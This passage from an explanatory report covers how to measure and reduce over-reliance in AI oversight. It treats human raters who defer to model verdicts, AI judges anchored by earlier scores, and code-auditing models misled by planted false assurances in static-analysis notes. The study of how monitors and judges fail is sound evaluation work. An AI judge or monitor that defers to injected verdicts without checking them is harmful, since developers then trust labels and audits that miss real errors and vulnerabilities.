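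The method needs more planted errors than one might expect. If a rater catches a share *c* of them, the number needed to estimate *c* to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / 0.1²

Estimating a rater's catch rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 planted errors if the rater catches half of them, 62 if the rater catches 80%, and 35 if the rater catches 90%. A developer who does not know the rate in advance should plan for 96. If one item in 20 is a planted error, the rater must judge 1,920 items to see that many. At five minutes an item, this takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. Estimating the rate to within five points would take four times as long.

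Smaller numbers of planted errors are enough for some purposes. If twenty raters see five planted errors each, the resulting 100 observations give a fair estimate of the group's average catch rate. Five errors can also expose someone who approves everything, because a rater who catches half of all errors would miss all five only about 3% of the time.

Testing raters with planted errors will probably overstate how well they catch errors in their normal work. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* warns that reviewers who know about the test may behave differently from usual, and that secret checks are more reliable but harder to carry out. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common. If a model is wrong on 2% of items and one item in 20 is a planted error, the rater sees errors in about 7% of items.

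Planted errors must also be as hard to spot as the model's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that required knowing which emissions count, so catching planted wrong digits would be weak evidence that graders catch other errors. Developers can plant only errors that someone has already recognised, so the catch rate remains unknown for any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed.

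Planting errors might reduce over-reliance as well as measure it, especially if raters learn which errors they missed. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, presenting targets more often and giving feedback had this effect, but also led to more false alarms. A developer would therefore need to include correct items in the test and count how many of them raters reject.

### Blind ratings and the choice of raters

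Another check is to hide the model's verdict on a random sample of items. If raters agree with the model on 80% of items when they see its verdict but only 70% when they don't, seeing the verdict changes about one judgment in ten. Unlike planted errors, this comparison needs no answer key and uses the model's real mistakes. Estimating the difference to within five points would take about 570 ratings with the verdict shown and 570 with it hidden.

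The comparison measures the model's influence. To determine whether that influence is harmful, an expert has to judge the items on which the blind ratings and the model disagree. Schlicker and colleagues had both unaided first answers and known diagnoses, so they could show that the AI's advice made people's answers worse. Someone who looked only at the final answers in the later blocks might have concluded that oversight was working, because people outperformed the failing AI.

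A developer can ask raters to record a verdict before they see the model's, and then to give a second one afterwards. Even if this cognitive forcing doesn't improve the final verdicts, the first ones provide independent evidence, and any change between the two shows how far the rater defers to the model. But raters who have worked with a model for some time may have picked up its tendencies, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did when their first answers drifted towards the network's bias. Separate raters who never see the model's verdicts would provide a cleaner comparison, but they would lose whatever real help the model gives, so their labels may be less accurate on difficult items.

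Developers could also choose raters who are less inclined to defer. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition (how much they enjoy mental effort) and concluded that cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. The evidence for this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the best ingredient to remove and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, and only the high group's rise was statistically significant. But the share who picked the right ingredient to remove rose by a similar amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group.

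A questionnaire about thinking habits is a weak basis for hiring raters. People who distrust AI might catch more errors, but they may also reject more correct answers. For factual work, a rater's record on planted errors and correct items is more relevant, but ten planted errors are too few to rank people, because a rater who catches 70% of errors on average could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. For ratings of taste or values, selecting one type of person also risks teaching the model that type's preferences.

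Careful selection of raters still leaves errors. Wen and colleagues removed people who agreed blindly with the model during training, but the rater in the open-access case passed that screening.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI judges don't get bored, and a developer can run thousands of them cheaply. They are clearly better than people at some tasks, as Anthropic's classifier was at stopping dangerous commands. But they can also give too much weight to an earlier verdict.

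In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and included an earlier score, drawn at random from below 4, the threshold for acceptance. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of answers that Claude accepted fell by 22 percentage points.

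In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score in its prompt was 1 or 3.9. A judge that believes an earlier score is genuine has some reason to consider it, but this response is hard to defend as sensible weighing of evidence. The prompt also differed in other ways, such as giving the attempt number, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole shift.

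The researchers found a similar effect on 441 marketing messages that people had labelled for compliance with the rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an older classifier's errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. When shown an earlier label, it also misjudged 17 of the 167 messages that it had judged correctly without one.

A warning to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on messages that had already been classified correctly. In a test on scores for one summary, the same warning did not reduce the shift in scores, and asking the model to reason step by step made the shift larger. The direct solution is to remove the earlier verdict from the prompt. Developers can do this for every item, which is one advantage of AI judges over people, who cannot forget a verdict they have just seen.

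Some tasks, however, require the judge to use another system's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code using notes from a static-analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao replaced some true notes with false ones. Some were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing or did not work.

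False assurances did much more damage than false alarms. Deepseek-chat found 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations and 64% when given false assurances about them. Of seven other models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because they led the model to look for the check and find it. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms in its answers but 28% of false assurances.

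When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. So its main failure during the audits was that it did not check the claims, much as people make omission errors when an aid does not prompt them to look.

Remedies for models have been as unreliable as those for people. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but on new ones the gain was small and could have been due to chance. Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes did little against false assurances. A separate step that checked every note and listed the refuted ones worked better, raising accuracy from 54% to 66% on unseen code. The gain for a second model, qwen-plus, was half as large and not statistically significant. The step also doubled the number of model calls.

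Over-reliance can persist when AI judges replace human raters. The judge may follow any verdicts in its prompt, and the people who check the judge may defer to it. If they review its verdicts one by one, they are again correcting labels that a model has filled in, and the corrected labels will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Developers still need labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. In both of these experiments, the researchers could recognise the judges' errors only because they had independent labels to compare with. Developers also need human ratings to find out what people want, which a judge can only predict. People can also look for errors that a judge shares with the model it is judging, since a second model with similar training may also miss them.

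### What researchers have tested on raters

The best-tested remedies for people who judge AI outputs change what the assistant shows them. In controlled experiments with raters, researchers have compared showing evidence with showing verdicts, and one-sided with two-sided arguments. They have also tested bonuses, with mostly disappointing results. Akter and colleagues tested a warning on only six people reviewing a model's labels. Microsoft (2024), which reviewed about 50 papers on over-reliance on generative AI, reports promising results from explanations designed to make checking easier, from models that express uncertainty in the first person, and from models that criticise their own answers. Its advice is for designers of products for ordinary users, who do different work from paid raters.

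Most of the evidence for cognitive forcing comes from other tasks, such as choosing ingredients and judging heart sounds. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, everyone gave an initial answer before seeing the model's, so there was no comparison group to show whether this helped. Answering first did not stop the freelancers from growing more confident in wrong answers. The evidence on accountability comes from flying, combat and hiring tasks, and the evidence for explaining automation errors comes from students in a simulated cockpit.

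Planted errors and blind ratings are well-established ways to measure errors in experiments, but there is little evidence on whether using them routinely makes raters more careful. Khan and colleagues selected their human judges for skill but did not compare them with unselected judges, so their study cannot show how much selection helps. None of these experiments trained a reward model on the resulting ratings, so they do not show whether a remedy that helps raters also improves the model trained on their judgments.
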